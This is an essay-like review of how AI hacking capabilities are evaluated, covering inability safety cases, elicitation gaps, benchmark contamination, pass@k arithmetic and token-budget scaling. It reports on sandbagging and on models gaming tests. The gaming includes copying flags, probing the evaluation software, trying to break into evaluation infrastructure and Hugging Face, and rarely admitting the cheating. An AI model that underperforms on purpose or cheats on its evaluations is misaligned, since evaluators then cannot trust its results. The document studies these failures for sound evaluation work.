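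The third cause is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test for strategic reasons, such as avoiding restrictions. Researchers have trained models to do this. In 2024 the usual view was that existing models were very unlikely to be capable of doing it unprompted, but that view needs checking again for newer models. The news site Forkast reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort. A model must be able to recognise a test in order to hold back only in tests, but recognising one does not mean that it is failing on purpose.

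Balesni and colleagues list ways to argue that a model isn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The evaluator can show that the model is unable to sandbag, monitor its reasoning for signs that it intends to, or train it on examples of excellent performance, which should make it hard to keep underperforming. The examples must be at least as good as the best work the model can do, and the model must be unable to resist the training. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game. Trials in which the organisers know which models are sandbagging can also be used to estimate the detection rate missing from the probability calculation above.

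### The case for inability

Governments and developers still have to decide whether to release a model, and many of those decisions have relied on a claim that the model can't do certain things. In 2024 AISI considered arguments from capability tests sufficient for the models of the time, which lacked the abilities behind certain severe risks. Such a claim can be made formally in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument, which holds that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The paper does not claim that the sketch would be sufficient for a real system.

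In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a collaboration between AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to hacking. They begin with risk models, each made up of an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert uses an AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. They argue that developers should test at least the easiest of these risk models, because an AI model that can't help with the least sophisticated harmful attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

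Evaluators next choose proxy tasks, in this case one set of CTFs for finding vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. They estimate, ideally by experiment, how well a non-expert and a "cybersecurity apprentice" would do on the same tasks with only internet search. They then need to show that a non-expert with the model does not reach the apprentice's level. They may test people who use the model, an agent working alone, or an agent with some human help. Including agents matters because a technically skilled attacker could build one that outperforms a person typing questions into a chat window.

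The template then requires evidence that the evaluators tried hard enough. They should keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further changes bring little gain. They should also document the process and let independent reviewers read the transcripts. How hard they must try depends on the attacker, so a case about amateurs needs less effort than one about intelligence services.

Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model does badly on. Attackers might keep their best techniques to themselves, and a state might have training data that no evaluator can match. To address the last two problems, they propose setting the threshold conservatively, so that the model would stay below the danger level even if its performance improved somewhat in the real world.

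This margin makes the argument stronger than a bare "it failed, so it can't". Let *u* be the upper limit from the tests, *g* an allowance for what attackers might add, and *h* the success rate at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The developer then needs

u + g < h

Suppose *h* is 50 per cent on some task. Ten failures in ten attempts give a *u* of 26 per cent and leave room for a *g* of up to 24 points. Three successes in ten give a *u* of 61 per cent, so the argument fails even if *g* is zero. The tests determine *u* but not *g*. Estimates of *g* have to come from how much elicitation has improved other models, which is a poor guide to how much an unusually good new method would add.

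The template has other weak points. Goemans and colleagues assume that the easiest attacks for people are also the easiest for models, which need not be true. Nobody can write a test in advance for novel attacks, so the template relies on monitoring the model after release and withdrawing it if necessary. They accept that a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already copied. They also assume, without support, that they have identified every important source of weak elicitation.

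The Virginia experiment would not satisfy the template even for the small model it tested. It used a single scaffold and did not train the model for the task, so its failures can't support a claim of inability. You and colleagues don't make that claim, and say the gap reflects the limits of current small models, "not a ceiling on the concept".

AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* limits the approach to systems whose capabilities are low enough. Confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because smaller errors in the tasks, pass marks or elicitation could then change the conclusion. For stronger models, AISI expects developers to rely on safeguards too. Its position is therefore much closer to Barnett and Thiergart's than the opposing labels suggest. They agree that a failure by a wide margin is reassuring in practice, at least while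 evaluators are better than attackers at eliciting capabilities, and that a near miss is not.

### A ceiling only for attackers

Barnett and Thiergart concede that, to assess misuse, evaluators don't need to know everything a model could ever do, only what a human attacker could get out of it. In the notation above, evaluators need an upper bound on C(m, A, t), where *A* is the set of methods available to attackers. The lack of a general ceiling doesn't matter here if evaluators can use every method in *A* and more, search at least as well as attackers would, and find nothing dangerous.

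Evaluators do have advantages. They may get a version of the model without safeguards, permission to fine-tune it and more computing power than most criminals can afford. Against an amateur on the public product, the condition is plausible. (Goemans and colleagues accordingly regard sandbagging as less of a concern in a case limited to misuse. That is reassuring only if the model would also hold back when an attacker was using it.)

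The condition is much harder to defend when the attacker is a state. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the best estimates of what such attackers can do are classified, so evaluators can't check whether they are ahead. Evaluators used to have some reassurance because a capable state could hack its targets without a model and had little reason to spend money on eliciting a mediocre one. That reassurance weakens as models offer attackers new abilities or large savings. AISI has good access and skilled staff, yet it said that a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve on its December results. If so, its method was not the best available to someone with the same access.

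The evaluators' advantage also has to last as long as the model is in use. Barnett and Thiergart note that it disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, because attackers can then do whatever the evaluators did. If the weights are published, attackers also have more time than the evaluators had. Every scaffold and training method invented while copies circulate is added to the set *A*, so a ceiling relative to attackers would have to cover methods that did not exist when the evaluators ran their tests.

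## Whether the success belongs to the model

A verified success sets a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model produced it. A captured flag proves that the checker received the right string. The agent may have obtained that string because of the surrounding software, a solution the model had already read, or a file someone forgot to delete. Researchers have studied copied answers and shortcuts fairly closely, but they know far less about how much the software contributes.

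### Running the controller without the model

The most direct way to find out what a model contributes is to remove it. In a controller-only baseline, the evaluator keeps the scaffold, the target and the scoring, and puts a fixed rule in the model's place. The rule might be to try one standard tool on each service, in order of rank. If s(rule, e, t) is the success rate of this arrangement on task *t*, the model's contribution is

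Δ(t) = s(m, e, t) − s(rule, e, t)

Suppose the full agent gets into a service in 9 of 10 runs, and the rule gets in 8 times. An attacker with the full agent benefits from all nine successes, but the model accounts for only about one of them. Subtracting the rule's successes from the agent's works best task by task. If each solves 5 of 20 tasks, but not the same 5, comparing only the totals would make the model appear to add nothing, even though the agent solves some tasks that the rule doesn't and fails others that the rule solves.

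You and colleagues did not run this baseline in their test of an 8-billion-parameter model, and they think a rule could plausibly have got into both services the agent got into. If a rule got into only the bind shell, the model would still get credit for three of the six successes.

The controller ranked the services but did not choose the commands, which counts in the model's favour. Anyone building the baseline would first have to write a rule matching tools to services. If that rule succeeded, it would show that a short lookup table can replace the model, but not that the original controller had been making the model's choices. For the bind shell, which takes a single connection, the table would be very short.

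In the GPT-4o experiment on the same practice machine, the software did more of the attack itself. Li and colleagues gave their scaffold a database of 3,253 real attack modules. When the model names a module that doesn't exist, the program compares the last part of the name with the real ones and substitutes the closest match. It also fills in settings the model leaves out. GPT-4o's 84 per cent success rate therefore probably includes attacks that the model specified wrongly. Two other scaffolds reached 49 and 19 per cent under what Li and colleagues call matched conditions. The comparison shows how much the success rate depends on the software, but it doesn't show what the software could do alone, because every setup included a model.

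Ablation studies usually have the same limitation, because they switch off parts of the scaffold and keep the model. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), adding a layer of tools to GPT-5.2 raised its score on a set of web-security tasks from 54 to 68. On a practice Windows network, the agent took over two machines with or without the added layer. This comparison measures what the tools add to the model. A controller-only baseline would instead measure the model's contribution. The two contributions need not sum to the total, since the tools and the model may each be useless without the other.

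Fixed rules can plan in addition to keeping records. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) describes an agent that leaves much of the planning to a conventional planning program. On 20 tasks, this improved efficiency and consistency more than giving the model a searchable library of attack tools or a structured planning file. A baseline that includes a good planner might therefore be hard to beat.

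### Old puzzles and live competitions

Even a model that chooses every command may be repeating a solution it has seen. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes training contamination, where benchmark material was in the model's training data, from solution contamination, where the agent finds the answer during the test. Solution contamination can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model.

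Training contamination is a serious possibility for the small model, because Metasploitable has been a standard teaching target since 2010 and many guides to it are online. You et al. say this possibility weakens the successes more than it excuses the failures. That seems right, because a model that had read the guides and still failed on most of the services would be less impressive than one that hadn't read them.

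One remedy is to use puzzles whose solutions nobody has published yet. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in five competitions in July and August 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WwCTF, SekaiCTF and scriptCTF. They combined three models with two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, and allowed three tries per task at about $3 each. Their software presented the six agents to the organisers as one team, forwarded only the first correct flag for each task, and hid each agent's progress from the others. For comparison, they ran the same combinations on 180 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, from competitions held between 2017 and 2023.

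| Model | Scaffold | Solved in live competitions | Solved on NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Mean | | 6.3% | 14.4% |

Every combination did at least twice as well on the old tasks. That doesn't mean memory doubled the scores, because the live tasks may have been harder. CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, gives each event a weight based on participation, results and community votes. The live events average 39.6 and the old ones 31.6. Lee and colleagues regard the two sets as broadly comparable, but they accept that the weights are a coarse guide and that they can't separate difficulty from contamination. (The models were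 also well behind the frontier by the time the paper appeared, so the low live scores say little about current ones.)

To isolate the effect of memory, Lee and colleagues used D-CIPHER and told GPT-4.1 and Gemini to rely only on their own reasoning, not on anything they had learned about the task in training. The number of solved tasks fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, which Lee and colleagues read as a sign of contamination. I would not put much weight on this result, because an instruction can't remove what a model learned in training, and this one may have discouraged the models from using general knowledge they were allowed to use.

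The gap could also be due to chance. If the 360 results in each group were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if there were no real difference.

The evidence of solution contamination is clearer. Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web-search tool and told it to begin with a search, as human players often do. Its solve rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6 to 24.1 per cent. They found 71 cases of cheating in the logs. The agent copied a flag from a website or repository in 63 of them and followed a published write-up in the other 8. One agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from it.

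The difference between the two solve rates is 62 solves among 540 combinations of model and task, so the 71 cases could account for the whole gain. They may account for only part of it, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks anyway. Searching also helped legitimately, for example by turning up a general guide to the relevant type of flaw.

Copying was much rarer in CAISI's logs. On the 40 tasks of Cybench, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge with an online flag or walkthrough, one for OpenAI's earlier model o3, and none for the other models. The instruction to search first may partly explain the difference. CAISI also found that agents had got a Cybench solution from a configuration file left within their reach, so cutting off the internet would not have prevented all copying.

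### How agents got their flags

A log of the agent's actions can show whether an attack took place. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. In each log they looked for the first step that exploited the target and the first appearance of the flag. They counted a flag as the result of an executed attack if it came from the target after an exploit. When a flag appeared only in the model's reasoning, a person decided whether the model had worked it out or remembered it.

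The 1,056 flags that the agents recovered divide as follows:

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Came from the target with no attack demonstrated | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Milner and colleagues treat the last three rows, 16.2 per cent of the flags, as unsupported. Exposed flags outnumber recalled and looked-up ones by about nine to one, which suggests that careless task design is a bigger problem in these benchmarks than contamination. But the method can't detect recall when a model remembers a walkthrough and carries out its steps, because the log then shows an executed attack. The 17 cases are therefore a minimum, which is consistent with the suspicion that memory raised the scores on NYU CTF Bench.

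The share of flags backed by an executed attack varies a good deal between benchmarks. These are medians over the six models:

| Benchmark | Runs that recovered a flag | Flags backed by an executed attack |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| HackTheBox tasks | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

Cybench was the hardest of the four benchmarks but had the largest share of unsupported flags, 31 per cent, so difficulty evidently doesn't prevent shortcuts. Some of those flags came from runs where the task had broken down. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it found the organisers' public repository and took the flag from the write-up. In a similar InterCode run, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it was meant to examine, called the challenge "well-known" and supplied the flag from memory.

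Counting only executed attacks lowers every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 per cent. That rule is too strict for a lower bound on ability, because a model that deciphers a message in its reasoning has solved the puzzle. Counting the confirmed derivations as well raises the supported share to 83.8 per cent.

Two language models labelled the logs, and security researchers rechecked a sample of 92. The researchers agreed with 93.5 per cent of the labels for executed exploits and 86.7 per cent of those for undemonstrated ones. If those rates hold for all the logs and every disputed case belongs in the other category, the executed share falls from 73 to about 70 per cent. A keyword search on the command that produced the flag did not distinguish the two categories. It marked 28 per cent of executed exploits and 29 per cent of undemonstrated ones as suspicious, so reviewers have to follow the whole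 sequence of actions.

### Attempted cheating and false successes

Agents also try shortcuts that don't work. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, without implying an intent to deceive. AISI used a language model to review the logs of its hacking tests and found that all five models had attempted to cheat without being prompted.

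The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent. The rate was 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. The models searched the web for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often.

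These percentages count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. After a failed attempt, the agent may solve the task properly or not at all. CAISI's logs from one comparison show that every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once and that none guessed correctly. Subtracting 14.1 points from GPT-5.4's solve rate would therefore be a mistake. AISI reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them.

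AISI's assurance can cover only the cheating that its reviewers can recognise. Its automated monitor may miss cases, so the attempt rates are also lower bounds. Asking the models isn't a reliable way to find the missed cases, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning isn't reliable either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87 per cent of its cheating cases.

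A shortcut can also connect runs that the evaluator counted as separate. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an agent left public messages, accounts and files on the internet, and later agents found and used them. Resetting the containers between runs could not have removed this material. A success that builds on an earlier agent's work is not an independent trial, so the confidence limits that assume independent attempts no longer apply.

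### When an attacker could take the same shortcut

Suppose an agent breaks into a machine by remembering a published walkthrough. A criminal could give the same model the same task and get the same result, so it isn't obvious that an evaluator should exclude the success.

The argument for counting the success is that a lower bound compares success rates, and the inequality behind it doesn't include how the model reasoned. A remembered attack harms the owner of a vulnerable server as much as one the model worked out. Attackers can also search the web, and CAISI accepts that full internet access is the most realistic condition for some tests. One of CAISI's examples comes from CVE-Bench, where an agent must use a particular vulnerability to cause a specified effect on a server. GPT-4o was supposed to trigger an endless loop, but it instead took the server offline by flooding it with data, which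 did not complete the task.

The argument against counting these successes is that a shortcut matters only if it also exists outside the test. Competition write-ups often contain flags, but companies don't publish the contents of their protected databases, so a copied flag sets a lower bound only on the ability to find published flags. A remembered attack is more useful, but only against systems with the same flaw. The attacker might also have found the walkthrough with an ordinary search, in which case the model did little more than save time.

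Each argument holds for some shortcuts. An evaluator can choose between them by checking whether the same route would work against a system outside the test. The remembered attack would work on any machine running the same flawed software, and flooding would work on servers as fragile as the one in the test, but the copied flag would be useless elsewhere. An exposed flag is a borderline case. Real owners do leave secrets in readable files, so finding one is a useful skill, but it doesn't show that the agent could carry out the attack the task was designed to measure. Claims about a model's reasoning, or about its ability against unfamiliar targets, need successes that recall and lookup can't explain.

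Cheating can reveal a more serious ability than completing the task would. When AISI accidentally set an impossible task, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation infrastructure. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. The Decoder also mentions that OpenAI models tried to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get a benchmark solution. A successful break-in of this kind would be strong evidence of what the model can do to a real organisation, even though the stolen flag would not count as a benchmark result. The evaluator should record the break-in separately, along with its target and conditions.

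### Checks for a sound report

Before testing a model, the evaluator should confirm that the agent can reach the target and that the intended solution works from the agent's starting position. AISI is adding these kinds of checks after the July incident, in which faulty instructions led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The evaluator should also search the environment for leftover answers and include some targets with no public write-ups. If the scaffold ranks targets, corrects commands or chooses tools, the report should include a controller-only result for each task.

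CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a new policy for hacking tests that lets agents install software packages and visit a list of approved sites. Limiting internet access this way prevents most copying, but it may block searches that a real attacker would make. Running the test with and without these limits and publishing both scores would show how much the result depends on access.

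An agent's instructions have to match the rules the evaluator will enforce. CAISI had never told its agents not to look up Cybench flags. On CVE-Bench, it had banned looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, even though it considered downloading the source code reasonable. CAISI revised its instructions to permit the download, forbid looking up published exploits, and make clear that causing the effect without using the specified vulnerability counts as a failure.

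Someone then has to read the transcripts. CAISI uses several language models as reviewers and has people check what the models flag. These reviewers became more reliable once they had the intended solution to compare with. Publishing the transcripts, or at least those for a representative subset of tasks, lets outsiders look for shortcuts that the evaluator missed.

Evaluators should state how they count runs in which the agent broke the rules. Suppose an agent captures 30 flags in 100 runs, and reviewers find that it copied 10 of them. Counting those 10 runs as failures gives a solve rate of 20 per cent, while dropping them gives 20 out of 90, or 22 per cent. The lower figure is the safer lower bound. The agent might have solved some of the 10 tasks honestly if it had not found the answers, but those runs are not evidence that it would have.

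## How much the same model gains from better prompts, tools and budgets

Even after an evaluator has read the transcripts, thrown out the copied flags and concluded that the model earned its score, the score depends on how the model was tested. A clearer prompt, a debugger or a longer run might raise it without changing the model's weights. The size of such increases gives some idea of how far the measured score is below what the model can do.

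Nobody can measure the elicitation gap directly, because the best method may be one that nobody has tried. An evaluator can only compare two methods, e₀ and e₁, on the same model and task:

s(m, e₁, t) − s(m, e₀, t) ≤ C(m, E, t) − s(m, e₀, t)

The left-hand side is the measured gain and the right-hand side is the gap, so the measured gain is only a lower bound on the gap.

Two scores can show an elicitation gain only if they come from the same weights, which can be hard to guarantee. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. The improvement between AISI's two rounds of testing therefore can't count as an elicitation gain.

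### From 0.05 to 1.00 on the same tasks

A well-documented case of a large gap comes from *CyberSecEval 2*, a test suite from Meta (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). Models were shown the source code of small programs containing a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets input spill into neighbouring memory. For each program, they had to supply an input that made it print a score it could not normally produce. They had to reply with the input alone, without writing out any reasoning or running anything. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1, and the team concluded that language models were not about to disrupt this kind of work.

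Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the format made the tasks unrealistically hard, since human researchers form a guess, test it and try again. Their scaffold, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic checker for its answers. Each attempt could last up to 16 steps. They also re-ran the original prompt to see how much of any gain came from more attempts alone.

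| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 10 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

These scores are averages that include partial credit, so 0.05 doesn't mean GPT-4 Turbo solved 5 per cent of the tasks. An input whose length fell within a certain four-byte range earned half a point. Every success Glazunov and Brand got with the original prompt earned only this half point, so twenty attempts without tools never produced a full solution.

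GPT-4 Turbo gained far more from the Naptime scaffold than from extra attempts. Twenty attempts with the original prompt added 0.18, while one attempt with Naptime added 0.69. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, extra attempts and the scaffold each added 0.01 alone but 0.26 together, so an evaluator who tested them only separately would have concluded that neither helped.

The original prompt also limited Flash's score. Like Naptime's, it omitted that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to explain this, Flash's score over twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

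On a second set of tasks, which asked for an input that would crash a program, some of the gain came from the test environment. Memory errors don't always cause a visible crash. Adding AddressSanitizer, a tool that makes them easier to detect, doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32, with the original prompt and no agent. Naptime raised the score to 0.36 in one attempt and 0.76 over twenty. The twenty-attempt score fell to 0.55 after the researchers removed an easy, unintended crash they had noticed in many of the programs.

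Glazunov and Brand showed that the earlier test had measured the models of 2024 under conditions that hid most of what they could do on those tasks. They did not claim to have built an automated security researcher. Every test program was small and certain to contain a flaw, whereas much of a security researcher's work is deciding where to look.

### Scaffolds that help less than expected

Other agents of that period also stopped before they had to. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, GPT-4 gave up in 38 per cent of its failures and ran out of rounds in another 25 per cent. The scaffold included a function for giving up, and later researchers who reused the scaffold removed that function to keep the agent working.

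Even a better scaffold can lack tools that some challenges require. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) presents CTFAgent, which solved 19 of the 46 challenges in picoCTF 2024. It ranked in the top 23.6 per cent of teams, well ahead of the scaffold from NYU CTF Bench. It failed some challenges that require heavy use of graphical tools such as Burp Suite, which its environment did not support.

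A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always give a higher lower bound on a model's ability, though dividing the work among several agents could plausibly help. Lee and colleagues compared D-CIPHER, which gives planning and execution to different agents, with EnIGMA, which uses a single agent with interactive tools. EnIGMA solved more of the old competition tasks with every model. The two scaffolds also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work.

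Adding tools can lower a score. In one attempt at the corrected crash tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.27 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22 in the AddressSanitizer set-up without an agent. With Naptime, they scored 0.22 and 0.19. Glazunov and Brand explain that an agent has to request the code, write a working script, run the program and report the result, and that smaller models struggle to complete all these steps in one attempt. With twenty attempts, both models beat their earlier scores.

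The same sensitivity appears in very small models. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion weights. They found that how the task was formulated affected scores more than prompting techniques did. Restrictions on the output format often lowered scores, and added reasoning structure could help or hurt.

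A shared scaffold is a doubtful way to compare models. If it suits one model better than another, the difference in scores partly reflects that fit rather than hacking ability. Reporting results from both a common set-up and the best set-up found for each model would show how the models compare under the same conditions and how well each does with a set-up that suits it.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

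Letting a model try again requires no new engineering. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a probability *p* = 0.1 of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* = 10 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. It would need 29 attempts to reach 95 per cent.

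Evaluators call this quantity pass@k. They usually estimate it by running more than *k* attempts and asking how often a random selection of *k* would contain a success. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With 3 successes in 12 attempts and *k* = 5, the calculation gives 1 − 126/792, or 84 per cent. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks.

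The order of those steps matters because putting an average success rate into the first formula usually gives too high an answer. Suppose a model succeeds 20 per cent of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. Its average is 10 per cent, from which the formula predicts that ten attempts per task will solve 65 per cent of the tasks, but they will solve only about 45 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo's results on the corrected crash tasks show a similar gap. With Naptime, the model scored 0.32 in one attempt, so the formula would predict 0.98 after ten if every task were equally hard. The actual score was 0.51, and ten more attempts raised it only to 0.55, because the model solved some tasks readily and made almost no progress on others.

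Attempts also stop being independent when the target changes in response. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, by Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, separates stateful environments from non-stateful ones. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords is stateful, since each failure makes the next attempt harder. A program that the attacker has copied to their own computer is not, because they can restore it and start again as often as they like. For a stateful target, Wei and colleagues set *k* to 1. (Attacking many different victims is another way to get more attempts, and it belongs with the assessment of misuse.)

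The formula also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. In a CTF, the checker does this. Someone who has ten answers, only one of them right, and must pick at random is back to a 10 per cent chance. Wei and colleagues argue that attackers seldom face this problem, because they can tell when they have decrypted a message or gained access to a protected account. That is convincing for break-ins, but less so for a suspected flaw in a system the attacker can't run, where every false lead takes time to investigate.

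McFadyen and colleagues used five benchmarks outside security to measure how much a model gains from being told whether each submitted answer is correct. In the comparison condition, the software only confirmed that it had saved the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmitting raised the solve rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. Even the 9.3-point gain is generous, because an attempt counted as solved if any submission in it was right. When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. They ran their two hacking benchmarks only with feedback, so those results apply to an attacker who can tell when the attack has worked.

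"Three attempts" can mean different things. Lee and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of three tries succeeded. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests agents on 39 Cybench challenges, averages the results of three runs and allows three flag submissions in each. For a model that succeeds in 30 per cent of runs, the any-of-three rule gives 66 per cent and the average gives 30. Both are valid lower bounds, the first for an attacker who can make three runs and the second for an attacker who makes only one.

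### Longer runs

An evaluator can also use extra compute to make a single attempt longer. This lets the model build on what it has found and fix its mistakes instead of starting over. Until recently, longer attempts made little difference to hacking scores, because models lost track of their findings or repeated the same steps.

That changed with the models released around November 2025, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with Irregular in March 2026. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both well above the usual limits. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were first solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also gained from larger budgets, but by less.

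To keep the longer runs within the models' length limits, AISI changed the scaffold to use compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary. The gain therefore reflects both the budget and compaction, and AISI acknowledges that it can't separate the scaffold's contribution exactly from the model's. It also warns that the samples were large enough to show the effect but too small for precise success rates.

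AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. Its post gives the example of a model that rises from 5 per cent at 2 million tokens to 30 per cent at 50 million, which would be roughly 5 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens. Each equal gain therefore costs more than the last, although AISI's runs at the 50-million limit cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60.

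Irregular proposes using cost per success to measure whether an attack is worth attempting. This is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. At $10 per run and one success in ten runs, each success costs $100. Cost per success is high when the token budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as successes appear, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker who cares about money would stop near the budget where cost per success is lowest, but one who needs to get into a particular system might spend well beyond that.

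AISI's later post, *More compute, more capability* (2026), argues that capability is a curve over compute rather than a single score. If the curve is still rising where the test ends, the score is only a lower bound. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task with the time a skilled person would need. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the tokens required grew roughly in line with human time, with considerable scatter. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

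AISI estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For the best models of mid-2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased this time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Progress over the preceding year also looked faster at the higher budget, with a trend about 60 per cent steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

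Had the curves levelled off by 50 million tokens? McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling before the limit *B*:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here *y* is the success rate in percentage points, and *g* is its growth per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak when *g* is below 1. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models they examined had a *g* above 1.

This is a lenient test of whether a curve is rising, however. A *g* of 1 corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling. With five runs per task there were 355 runs for each model, so two late successes would be enough to put a model over the line. The finding shows that none of the curves had gone completely flat, but not that much more lay just beyond the limit. (AISI does report that the latest models scored higher still with more than 100 million tokens.)

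A curve can flatten for several reasons. On The Last Ones, where the team counted completed steps out of 32, the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview, the newest, was already completing most of the steps. In other tests, a cap on turns or a poor memory system can flatten the curve even though the model could have gone further.

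More compute doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software-engineering performance by about 25 per cent. But on TerminalBench, one of the two benchmarks behind that figure, scores rose only 1.3 points between about 7 million and 10 million tokens. Hacking probably benefits from more compute because an agent can test an exploit and see whether it works.

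### Improving an agent for under $36

The experiments so far mostly changed what evaluators gave the model. Wei and colleagues asked how far an attacker could improve an agent with a little rented hardware and no outside expertise. They ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an openly available model, in the NYU scaffold, using 54 InterCode tasks for development and another 36 for testing.

"Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents" lists five things an attacker can change, which it calls degrees of freedom. Four leave the model's weights alone: making more attempts, allowing more rounds per attempt, rewriting the prompt after a failure, and redesigning the agent's workflow before the attack. The fifth, training the model on its own successful attempts, changes the weights, so it belongs with the discussion of fine-tuning.

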